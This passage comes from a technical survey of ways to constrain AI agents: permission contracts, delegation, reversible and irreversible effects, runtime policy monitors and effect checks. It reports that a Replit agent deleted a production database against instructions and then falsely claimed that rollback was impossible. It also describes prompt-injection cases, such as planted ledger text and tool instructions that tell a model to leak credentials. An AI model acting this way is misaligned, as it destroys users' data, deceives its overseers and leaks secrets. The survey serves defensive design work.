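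3. Planted text in a ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but it no longer has that right.
4. The agent posts its summary, which may contain only a status and totals.

PORTICO ends a right once it has served its purpose, while the Trust Ratchet ends it when keeping it would become dangerous. PORTICO can also add a right partway through a task, whereas the Agent Access Model has to include every right at the start. For the time-out task, the Agent Access Model's template would have to cover `src/serialization.py` before anyone knew the agent would need it.

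The accounting example also has a drawback, because the agent loses access to the support desk, which handles exceptions, before it reads the ledgers. If comparing the ledgers reveals a problem that the processor has to fix, somebody must authorize a new task. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block some harmless work, and suggests using those denials to improve later templates. The design comes with no measurements, so nobody yet knows how much work it would block.

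### Passing rights to other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The coding agent might ask a helper to edit `src/serialization.py` while it works on the API file. If the helper inherits all of the first agent's permissions, a temporary permission can spread to programs that never needed it and last longer than the step it was granted for.

In AgentCap, the first agent can give the helper a token derived from its own. Suppose the original token allows action *a* on resource *r*, for up to *b* calls until time *e*, and the right may be passed on *d* more times. The helper's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

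*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

The gateway in front of the tools checks every link in the chain of tokens, back to the one the policy engine signed, so revoking any token disables all the tokens derived from it. In two controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session.

These rules require the resource to stay the same, so an agent with a token for a whole folder can't pass on access to just one file. They also compare each helper only with its parent. An agent with one call left could give one call to each of two helpers, so the gateway also has to count the helpers' calls together. IntentCap's leases are more flexible, because the checker accepts any subtask lease that is narrower than its parent lease.

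Both systems limit a helper's permissions but not its authority. Suresh and Gao stress that sending another agent information doesn't give it any rights, but the receiver may use its existing rights on the sender's behalf. If a helper that can't publish packages reports that the release is ready, the first agent may publish it.

The Agent Access Model deals with part of this problem by giving all the agents on a task the same limit. If a helper reads a protected file, every agent on the task loses the outside connections listed in the policy. An attacker then can't use one agent to read a secret and another to send it out. But a helper that reads a protected file can also interrupt work elsewhere in the task.

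An agent that works for several people raises a different problem. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. If the agent summarizes a discussion using Alice's figures and then answers a question from Bob, it may reveal the figures to him. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved. A company can run a separate agent for each person or limit the shared agent to what everyone is allowed to see, but either choice makes the agent less useful. Saving answers makes a leak more likely, because the agent may give Bob an answer it produced using Alice's permissions.

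### When the contract differs from what the user wanted

All these systems enforce a written description of the task. Santos-Grueiro is explicit about this, and distinguishes the actions that the task really justifies from those that the contract says are justified. PORTICO's guarantees cover only the second set. If *U* is the set of actions the user would want at some step and *P* is the set the contract permits, there are two kinds of error:

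| Error | What happens | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in *U* but not in *P* | The agent can't finish | The user, usually soon |
| Actions in *P* but not in *U* | The agent can do something unwanted | Perhaps nobody, until it does |

Santos-Grueiro produced both failures by changing the contract for the time-out task. Without the rule for `src/serialization.py`, the agent couldn't complete the work. When a mistaken rule allowed access to the packaging notes, PORTICO granted that access. Making the serialization file available from the start removed the need for a grant, but the access was no longer temporary.

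When a right ends also depends on the contract. Passing tests suggest that an edit is finished but don't prove it. They might pass before the agent has handled an important case, and if they never pass, the agent keeps its access until something else closes the grant. The sample contract also lets the agent edit the API test file, so if the grant depends on that test, the agent can influence a result that PORTICO treats as trusted.

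Somebody also has to write these contracts. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one collection, which suggests an organization could reuse much of the work. The study didn't measure how long a contract takes to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

A model could instead write the policy for each task, as it does in Progent. In Suresh and Gao's comparison, using GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 78.35% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, whose policies often ruled out values that the agent turned out to need. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap because its developers wrote their policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while a company would have to anticipate requests that nobody has made yet.

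Letting the model read the project first would help it write a better policy, but text planted in the project could then influence the rights it chooses. AC4A has a mode in which a model creates any missing permission and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "YOLO" and say it offers no security beyond a log.

Records of earlier runs are another source of evidence. The Agent Access Model flags rights that agents never use and denials that repeatedly coincide with failed tasks, so that a person can review the template. Silverlock warns against acting on these signals automatically, because an unused right may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

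Even a contract that grants only what the task needs can permit the wrong action. Suppose a user asks an agent to fit a new meeting into a busy day, expecting it to move an existing one. The agent might instead delete events to make room, an example Sharma and Grossman give. In their sample calendar, permission to change events on a given day also covers deleting them, so AC4A would allow the deletion. Removing the permission immediately afterwards would not restore the events.

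## Reversible and irreversible effects

When an agent deletes calendar events to make room for a meeting, the user may be able to restore them. Suppose the calendar keeps deleted events in a trash folder for 30 days. A user who notices the same afternoon can restore them in a few clicks. If she notices only after the events were due to happen, she can still restore the entries, but she has already missed the events. And if the calendar emailed guests that an event was cancelled, restoring the entry doesn't retract those emails.

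An effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent's own working memory, including the disclosure of information. For example, deleting a calendar event can change both the calendar and what the guests believe. Restoring the event from the trash folder undoes only the change to the calendar.

### Four classes

Effects fall into four classes, according to what the best available repair achieves:

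| Class | What the repair achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly undoable | Everything is as it was, and nobody acted on the change in the meantime | The harness puts back the saved version of a source file |
| Repairable by a compensating action | A further action corrects the result, but leaves traces | A shop refunds a mistaken payment |
| Recoverable at a cost | People get most of it back by spending time or money | A company restores last night's backup and re-enters today's orders |
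| Irreversible | Nobody can undo it within the time and cost that matter | A competitor has read the customer list |

The boundary between the last two classes is not sharp. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by whether a system can roll them back, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. An action that takes a week of an engineer's time to compensate for might therefore be irreversible for a freelancer but not for a bank.

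In classical AI planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. That definition doesn't mention who has to perform the sequence. If the agent also empties the trash folder, the company that runs the calendar may still have a backup, but it probably won't search it for one customer. The definition also ignores time. Let *n* be how long it takes somebody to notice the effect, *r* how long the repair takes, and *w* how long a repair remains possible and useful. The effect is reversible in practice only if

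*n* + *r* ≤ *w*

For the calendar, the window for undoing a deletion (*w*) is 30 days or the time until the event, whichever is shorter. A user who checks her calendar daily may therefore be able to undo a deletion that would be irreversible for someone who checks less often.

### Gray's real actions

Database engineers had to classify actions this way long before language models. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or all leave no effect. A bank transfer, for example, mustn't take money out of one account without putting it into another. If a transaction fails halfway, the system has to deal with the steps it has already carried out, and Gray distinguishes three kinds:

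- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing. Work on a temporary file is an example.
- **Protected** actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples include operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Each protected action adds an entry to a log so that the system can restore the old value. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus used to retrace his steps in the Labyrinth. Restoring old values doesn't undo irreversible effects outside the system.

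The system postpones real actions by writing them in the log and carrying them out only when the transaction commits, making its outcome final. Each postponed action has a name, such as a sequence number, so that a system restarting after a crash can discard duplicates. After a commit, only another transaction can correct a mistake. For example, an employer that has underpaid somebody runs a compensating transaction that pays the difference.

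Gray's classes describe what a system can do by itself. A cash machine can't take back banknotes it has dispensed, but the bank can charge the customer's account. The withdrawal is therefore a real action for the machine but a repairable one for the bank. Similarly, an operation can be a permission in the harness but not in the kernel.

### A saga for a business trip

A database usually locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction ends, which is fine for a transfer that takes a second but not for a trip that somebody arranges over several days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into smaller transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ that each commit immediately. Each has a compensating transaction, *C*₁ for *T*₁ and so on. The system guarantees that one of these sequences will run:

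*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The second sequence is for a job that has to stop after step *j*. Suppose an agent books a business trip:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a seat on a flight | Cancel the seat |
| 2 | Book a hotel room | Cancel the room and pay the hotel's fee |
| 3 | Rent a car | Cancel the car |

If no car is available, step 3 fails and the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. The harness cancels the hotel, then the flight. The traveller is not left with a half-booked trip, but the hotel keeps its fee.

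Cancelling the seat is different from restoring the old data. If the flight had 40 reservations before the agent booked its seat, and other customers then made two more, the total would be 43. *C*₁ has to subtract one, which leaves 42. Writing back the old value of 40 would erase the other two customers from the count. Garcia-Molina and Salem make this point about their airline example, and it applies to any agent that works on data other people are changing.

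The last step of a saga needs no compensation, because the job is complete once that step succeeds. It's therefore the natural place for an action that nobody can undo, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. A job with two such actions is harder, since the second might fail after the first has succeeded.

### Traces that compensation leaves

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out when compensation exactly undoes a transaction. If no other transaction has read the changed data, compensation restores the old values. Any transaction that did read the data may have behaved differently as a result, so compensation may not undo every effect.

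In one example, a flight has 100 seats. Customers have reserved 95, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. One customer's transaction reserves the last five seats. A second customer then asks for three and is rejected, after which the first customer cancels.

| | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|
| After the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the first customer had never booked | 98 | 10 |

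Korth and colleagues call compensation sound if the other transactions could have produced the same final state without the cancelled transaction. This cancellation isn't sound by that standard, although they consider it acceptable. The airline's records are correct, but three people don't have seats they would have had if the cancelled transaction had never run.

Compensation is sound if its operations commute with those of the other transactions, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Adding and subtracting reservations commute as long as the flight has room for everyone. But an agent's mistaken edit to a function in `src/serialization.py` rarely commutes with a colleague's later edit to the same function.

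### A message that has already left

Programs often save checkpoints, which are copies of their state that they can return to after a crash. But if a program returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the receiver still has a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. The receiver must then go back too, and so must any program it has since sent messages to. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* how this can cascade until every program is back at the start.

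A system can't roll back a person or device that has received its output. A printer, for example, can't unprint a character. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it therefore has to make sure that it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output-commit problem.

Suppose an agent in a virtual machine emails a client, then breaks something, and the harness restores a snapshot from before the email. The client still has the message, but the restored machine has no record of it, so the agent may well send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent works showing that restoring a checkpoint can repeat external actions unless the system records which effects it has released. It adds that retrying is safe only if a repeat makes no difference, something discards duplicates, or there is evidence that the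 first attempt never happened.

Duplicates are harder to recognize when a model writes the messages, because it may word the second email differently. For ordinary programs, Elnozahy and colleagues describe logging every unpredictable event and replaying the log after a crash. A harness could similarly save the model's responses and replay them instead of calling the model again. This would return a crashed agent to where it was before the crash, but it wouldn't correct the agent's mistakes, since the replay would repeat them.

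### Measuring lost options

Some effects close off far more possibilities than others, and some AI researchers have tried to measure this. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) sought to keep reward-trained agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the shortest route. Their method reduces the agent's reward according to how many situations the agent can no longer reach.

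Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. If nothing happens by chance, *R*(*x*; *y*) = *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If no route exists, *R* is 0. (With chance events, *R* is an expected value under the agent's best strategy.) Relative reachability compares the actual state *s* with a baseline state *s′*:

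*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of all states, so *d* is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't cancel out losses.

Take a single file that can be in place, in the trash or erased. The agent can move it in one step between the first two states, and can erase it in one step from either. With *γ* = 1, distance doesn't matter and *R* is simply 1 or 0:

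| Starting from | To "in place" | To "in the trash" | To "erased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the trash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the file left in place, as it would be if the agent did nothing. Moving the file to the trash has a penalty of 0, because every state is still reachable. Erasing it has a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. With *γ* = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.03 for moving the file to the trash, since restoring it takes a step, and about 0.63 for erasing it.

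An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase and breaking a hundred received the same penalty. In a small simulated test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction made the starting state unreachable. Under the older measure, the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. Under relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side instead.

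The baseline against which an agent's effects are compared matters as much as how the difference is measured. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. They recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and projecting both cases forward to catch delayed damage. On a shared project, this would keep an agent from treating others' edits as damage to prevent.

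The formula requires a list of every state, the routes between every pair of states, and a simulator that predicts what happens if the agent does nothing. Real computer systems lack most of these. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical beyond very simple simulated worlds. It also gives every state equal weight, so losing a temporary file can count as much as losing a customer's records, though they suggest adding weights.

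Another problem is that *R* measures what the agent can reach, not what the user can reach. With *γ* = 1, an agent that encrypted every file and kept the only key would receive no penalty for making the files unreadable to the user, because the agent could always decrypt them.

### Making effects undoable

Designers try to make an agent's actions easier to reverse, mostly by keeping the old version of whatever the agent changes or by delaying any step that can't be undone.

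| Technique | How it works | What it doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The harness saves the state of a machine or folder and can return to it | Messages already sent, and other people's later work |
| Copy-on-write files | The agent's changes go into a separate layer over the originals | Programs outside that need the changes straight away |
| Staging copy | The agent works on a copy, and somebody applies the result to the real data | Differences between the copy and the real data |
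| Draft | The agent writes a message and a person sends it | People who send without reading |
| Delayed sending | Messages wait in an outbox before they leave | Mistakes that nobody notices during the wait |
| Protected backup | The agent has no way to delete or overwrite the copy | Leaked data, and changes since the last backup |

For the time-out task, copy-on-write files would work like this:

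1. The harness mounts the project read-only and places an empty writable layer on top. The agent sees the two as one folder.
2. When the agent edits `src/serialization.py`, the file system copies the file into the upper layer and changes only that copy.
3. If the agent deletes `notes/packaging.md`, the file system puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the file. The original remains underneath.
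4. The developer compares the layers, then merges the changes she wants or throws the upper layer away.

Until step 4, the agent's file changes are exactly undoable, because no program outside the sandbox has acted on them. Merging ends that guarantee.

Delayed sending applies Gray's treatment of real actions to email. An "undo send" feature holds the message for a few seconds, so cancelling it within that time is an exact undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related design in which a service rejects stale proposals and releases the rest through an outbox that tolerates repeats. Postponing an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's price before choosing a product can't wait until the end of its task to ask for it.

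Backups work only if the agent can't destroy them. Let *K* be the set of copies of some data, including the original, and *D* the copies that the agent can destroy, directly or through other programs. The data is safe from deletion only if

*K* \ *D* ≠ ∅

Gray recommends keeping log records on several devices that fail independently. Independent disks protect against hardware faults, but with an agent the copies also need independent credentials. If the cloud key on the developer's laptop opens both the company's database and its backup storage, *D* may contain every copy.

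### Undo systems built for agents

In 2024, Patil and colleagues at Berkeley presented GoEX, a runtime for executing actions chosen by language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to approve it beforehand. GoEX therefore let users undo actions where possible and limited the potential damage from those that couldn't be undone.

Few systems have followed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that 27 of 435 works (about 6%) offered any kind of rollback. The count includes reverting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing outside effects such as payments. The last of these is even rarer. Many of the 435 works are about memory and had no particular reason to include an undo feature, so the figure reflects research priorities more than the state of products.

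The newer systems mostly adapt sagas. An important difference between them is where the compensation comes from:

- In SagaLLM (2025), according to *POLAR*, a model writes the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure.
- STRATUS (2026) has a separate undo agent that maintains a stack of executed actions. A severity score determines whether a group of actions stands or gets reversed.
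- POLAR derives the recovery steps from a formal description of the tools and their relations, so that people can inspect them before the action.
- Planarian combines snapshots of local files with recorded compensations for remote changes.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a procedure for handling failed tool calls. RAC first retries the call if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it prompts the model for an alternative. If the alternative also fails, RAC uses its log of completed actions to work out which ones depended on others, and compensates for the dependent ones first. For example, it would cancel a hotel booking before the flight it was meant to match. RAC then gives the model a report so that the model can make a new plan.

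RAC starts this procedure when a tool reports an error. An agent that successfully deletes the wrong calendar event gets no error, so another check has to detect the mistake. Compensation can also fail, and Planarian's main assumption is that compensations exist and succeed, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

Undoing an action also requires permission. If PORTICO withdraws the agent's access to `src/serialization.py` once the tests pass, the agent can't reverse its own edit, so the harness or the developer must keep the right to do so. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that allows an action also allows its compensation if the condition for the action later stops being true. The paper labels each action as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for actions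 that are not compensable. It also warns that compensation is hard when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin said Replit had deleted his production database, which held live data, despite his instructions not to change any code without permission.

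The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In later posts, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) instead reports that he recovered the data manually. Most of the details come from Lemkin, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

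The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that covered database changes. The deletion was therefore recoverable, and the agent had wrongly classed it as irreversible. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand. The guide also says that a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including any useful work.

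Masad said Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. The company's *Data recovery* page now lists checkpoints for development databases and restoration to a chosen time for production ones. The Core plan keeps seven days of production history. A missing database is obvious within hours, but if an agent put wrong values in one column and nobody noticed until day eight, the history would contain only the wrong values.

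The case is a good reason not to rely on a model's claim about whether an effect is reversible. The service's documentation is better evidence, and a test restore is better still.

### Four hard cases

*Revisable by Design* separates an agent's context from the state of the world and holds that actions which don't change the world never need rolling back. But reading a secret such as a cloud key can disclose it, because the agent's next prompt usually includes the key and is sent to the company that runs the model. Nobody can make a recipient forget a secret. The developer can cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes the leaked copy useless but doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with it. A patient's medical record can't be replaced, so disclosing it is irreversible. Information-flow control, such as CaMeL's labels, tries to prevent the disclosure.

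Suppose a database has one backup. Deleting either copy is recoverable because the other remains, but deleting both is irreversible. If an agent deletes the backup first, nobody loses any data and users notice nothing, but deleting the database would then be permanent. A check that looks at each deletion separately could classify both as recoverable if it assumed that the backup still existed.

A developer can fully undo the publication of a package only until someone downloads it, which may take just minutes because many build systems fetch new versions automatically. After that, whether the harm can be repaired depends on what the package does. If it sets the wrong time-out, a corrected version repairs most of the harm, except for requests that have already failed. But if it copies passwords from every machine that installs it, releasing a corrected version does nothing about the passwords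 already copied. The same tool call, made with the same permission, can therefore have repairable or irreversible effects depending on the contents of the package.

Suppose an agent changes 600 customer records over two weeks, and the harness logs every old value, so each change can be undone in one step. With *γ* = 1, relative reachability assigns no penalty to any of the changes, or to all 600 together. With *γ* = 0.99, a value that Krakovna and colleagues used, the reachability of the original state falls to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, so the changes together are treated as close to irreversible. The second result is more realistic if some of the edits were right and staff have since acted on them, because somebody then has to examine each record. At five minutes per record, that takes 50 hours. Restoring a snapshot from before the first edit would take one step, but it would also erase two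 weeks of everybody else's changes.

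## Checks made just before an action takes effect

A harness could have caught the 600 changes to customer records by counting them. Each change was permitted and could be undone, so no permission list would have blocked it. But if the agent had needed a person's approval after every 100 changes, somebody would have looked at its work by about the third day.

To apply such a rule, software between the agent and its tools has to check each action just before it takes effect. Somebody sets a fixed boundary, such as a mount or an egress allowlist, before the agent starts. A check at the moment of action can also use facts that didn't exist then:

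| What the check uses | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| The arguments of the call | Refund less than $500 |
| Earlier actions | Give at most one refund per order |
| The source of the request | Email only an address that the user supplied |
| The current state of a service | Delete the database only if a backup still exists |

The last rule would stop an agent that deletes the only backup and then the database.

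The refund rules come from Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He argues for an exact layer of control outside the agent, because the flexibility that makes an agent useful also makes it hard to limit from within. His sample policy allows a refund only if `context.input.amount < 500`. That condition looks at one call at a time, so an agent could still issue a hundred refunds of $499. He also suggests a stronger pair of rules: a refund can't exceed the original purchase price, and each order gets only one. If order *i* cost *p*ᵢ, then whatever text the agent reads,

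total refunds ≤ Σ *p*ᵢ

This holds only if the check takes the price from the order record. If it accepted a price from the agent, the agent could raise its own limit.

A check must also apply to the action that takes effect. After a check approves a write to `notes/summary.md`, another process might replace that file with a link to a different one before the write begins. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes a runtime, Rex, that checks every operation in a script before making the system call. Where possible, Rex uses file descriptors instead of paths, because a descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if the path later leads to a different one.

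### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that watches a program's steps and can stop the program before a step that would break a rule. The monitor remembers the past, but it doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

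- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs. If a run *σ* is not in *P*, it has a finite beginning *τ* such that

*τρ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *ρ*

The monitor has to stop the program before it completes *τ*. A rule that meets the conditions may still be unenforceable in practice, because the monitor must also be able to observe and prevent the forbidden step.

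The rule "The agent must eventually delete its copy of the customer data" fails the last condition because, however long the agent has waited, it might still delete the copy later. A deadline would make the violation detectable, but stopping the agent at the deadline wouldn't delete the copy.

### One rule as a state machine

"No outbound request after reading customer data" does meet the conditions, and is close to Schneider's own example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. He represented such rules as machines that move between states as the program acts. This one needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in the clean state:

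| State | Agent reads customer data | Agent makes an outbound request | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

A run might go like this:

1. The agent downloads a library's documentation. The state is clean, so the monitor allows it.
2. The agent reads `customers/march.csv`. The monitor allows this too and moves to the exposed state.
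3. The agent runs a script that totals the month's orders. The state doesn't change.
4. The agent tries to upload the totals to a charting website, and the monitor refuses.

The monitor needs to store only one bit, but the rule is still difficult to write. The next prompt to a cloud model is itself an outbound request, so the rule must either exempt that connection or stop the agent altogether. The rule must also specify when the state can return to clean. Starting a new conversation empties the prompt, but an agent that saved the data in a file could read the file in the new conversation and send the data then.

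### Why exact secrecy needs two runs

The rule blocks the upload in step 4 even though it may be harmless, because a monitor that observes only one run cannot determine whether an output reveals a secret.

Consider two agents that read the customer list and may then post "No problems today" on a public status page. Agent A always posts the message. Agent B posts it only if a company called Acme isn't on the list.

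| | Acme is not a customer | Acme is a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Posts "No problems today" | Posts "No problems today" |
| Agent B | Posts "No problems today" | Posts nothing |

When Acme isn't a customer, both agents take the same steps. Agent A reveals nothing about the list, but anyone who knows how Agent B works learns that Acme isn't on it. The agents differ in what they would have done with another list, so the rule "reveal nothing about the list" fails Schneider's first condition.

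Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state the exact requirement for agents, whose behavior is partly random. Take two situations that are identical except for the secret, *s*₀ in one and *s*₁ in the other. The probabilities of everything the agent might send out must be nearly the same in both:

*d*(outputs with *s*₀, outputs with *s*₁) ≤ *δ*

Here *d* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and *δ* is the largest distance allowed. A monitor can refuse Agent B's post, but not for breaking this requirement.

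The same difficulty explains Garby and colleagues' finding that CaMeL can miss what an unchanged variable reveals. TACIT's compiler can do better in principle because it examines the code, which determines what happens in every run, whereas a monitor has to approximate. The two-state rule cautiously refuses both agents' posts, which needlessly blocks Agent A.

### One exit and a shared history

In October 2026, AWS released a sandbox that enforces rules of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the sandbox is a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors. It uses Seatbelt to confine the agent and routes its activity through four checkpoints: an interpreter for shell commands, another for Python code, a broker for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and a gateway for network traffic. Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, explains that the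 sandbox is meant to ensure that the agent can reach anything outside it only through these checkpoints.

All four checkpoints submit actions to the same policy engine, which blocks any action that no rule permits. They also record events in one shared history, so if a Python script reads a file in the customer-data folder, the engine can block a later web request from a shell command. If each checkpoint kept a separate history, the gateway would have no record of the file read and would still be in the clean state.

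Schneider's monitor ends a program that is about to break a rule, but Strands Box returns an error and lets the agent continue. In AWS's demonstration, an agent can post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait and try again. Returning an error is more practical than ending a long task, though a detailed error could help an agent look for a way around the rule.

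The rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language that checks one request at a time (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A Dogwood rule can also depend on whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values were involved, or the total of some quantity. AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. By Schneider's result, an engine can't enforce those just by refusing actions.

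### Tests before a push, and $100 a day

Brooker's examples for Strands Box include allowing `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, only after tests pass, and capping a payments service at $100 a day. Both rules are easy to state, but a careless version of either would allow some actions it is meant to block.

If the first rule only requires that tests have passed at some point, the agent can pass them, change `src/serialization.py` and push untested code. A better rule moves to a "tested" state when the tests pass and back to "untested" whenever a file changes. This works only if the engine detects every change.

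The sandbox's main blind spot is files that a developer grants the agent directly in a settings file called `box.toml`. The operating system still confines the agent to those files, but reads and writes there don't reach the policy engine or its history. If the developer grants the project folder this way, edits never reset the rule to "untested". Similarly, the two-state machine would stay in its clean state if the developer granted the customer-data folder directly. The developer can avoid this by not granting such files directly, so that the agent has to reach them through the interpreters.

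For the payment cap, the engine has to add up recent payments. If *a* is the new amount and *S* is the total over the last 24 hours, the rule is

*S* + *a* ≤ 100

A rule based on calendar days would be looser, since an agent could spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. Deciding when a payment starts to count is harder. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third takes the total to $6,000 and the engine refuses it. But counting requests probably means counting failed ones too, so an agent whose $60 payment fails might have to wait a day to retry it. The cap also applies only to the history the rule reads, so two agents with separate histories could spend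 $100 each.

### What a policy engine adds to the trusted code

Strands Box has a larger trusted computing base than a plain sandbox because it includes interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols. Brooker says AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily. But he concedes that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. Seatbelt would presumably still confine the agent's own process in some of these cases, but it wouldn't help if the bug were in a checkpoint that has access to resources outside the sandbox.

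Rules that depend on earlier events need a reliable record of those events. The requirements InfoQ lists include trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. The record is also sensitive because it contains what the agent's tools handled.

These rules are also harder to verify. Cedar's tools can mathematically prove facts about a set of rules, such as that no request of a certain kind can succeed. When AWS released Dogwood, those tools couldn't analyze conditions about past events, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language from Cedar.

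In December 2026, AWS introduced Greenlight, a preview service in which a language model drafts policies for AI agents from a company's procedures and records. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service uses logic to find conflicting rules and unapproved routes to resources. The service also tests a proposed rule against recorded tool calls and shows the team which ones it would have blocked. This is a sensible way to find rules that are too strict, but it is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because the records may not contain the attack or mistake the team should worry about.

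### Checking effects against the user's request

Strands Box relies on rules that people set in advance. PACE, the system that Li and colleagues propose, instead derives some of its limits from each user's request.

Li and colleagues also explain why reviewing a tool before installing it isn't enough. Their example is a mail tool that comes with written instructions for composing messages and code that sends whatever the model composes. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, while another tells the model to copy in a credential. Both versions have the same code, so a code review can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues prove that a reviewer whose evidence can't separate a safe version from a leaking one can't justify removing the checks on either. The proof doesn't apply to a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the credential.

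PACE checks each tool call as follows:

1. It freezes the call, so that the agent can't change an argument after the check.
2. It compares each argument with values from earlier in the run, to find out whether it came from the user, a web page or somewhere else.
3. It looks up a description of the tool's effects, which specifies the operation, the resource it changes and whether the change lasts.
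4. A path check looks for a route from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If there is one, PACE looks for a way to cut it, which usually means blocking the call.
5. An effect check compares the described effects with limits derived from the user's request, including the permitted resources, the budget and an expiry time. Nothing the model writes can widen these limits.
6. PACE allows, changes or blocks the call, and records the outcome for later checks.

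The proofs cover PACE's strict configuration, but the team tested a more lenient one, in which the effect check can allow a call that the path check blocked. Across eight benchmarks and three models, the lenient configuration had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, and task scores fell by less than three percentage points. Its weakest result was on one set of injection attacks against GPT-5.6 Luna, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

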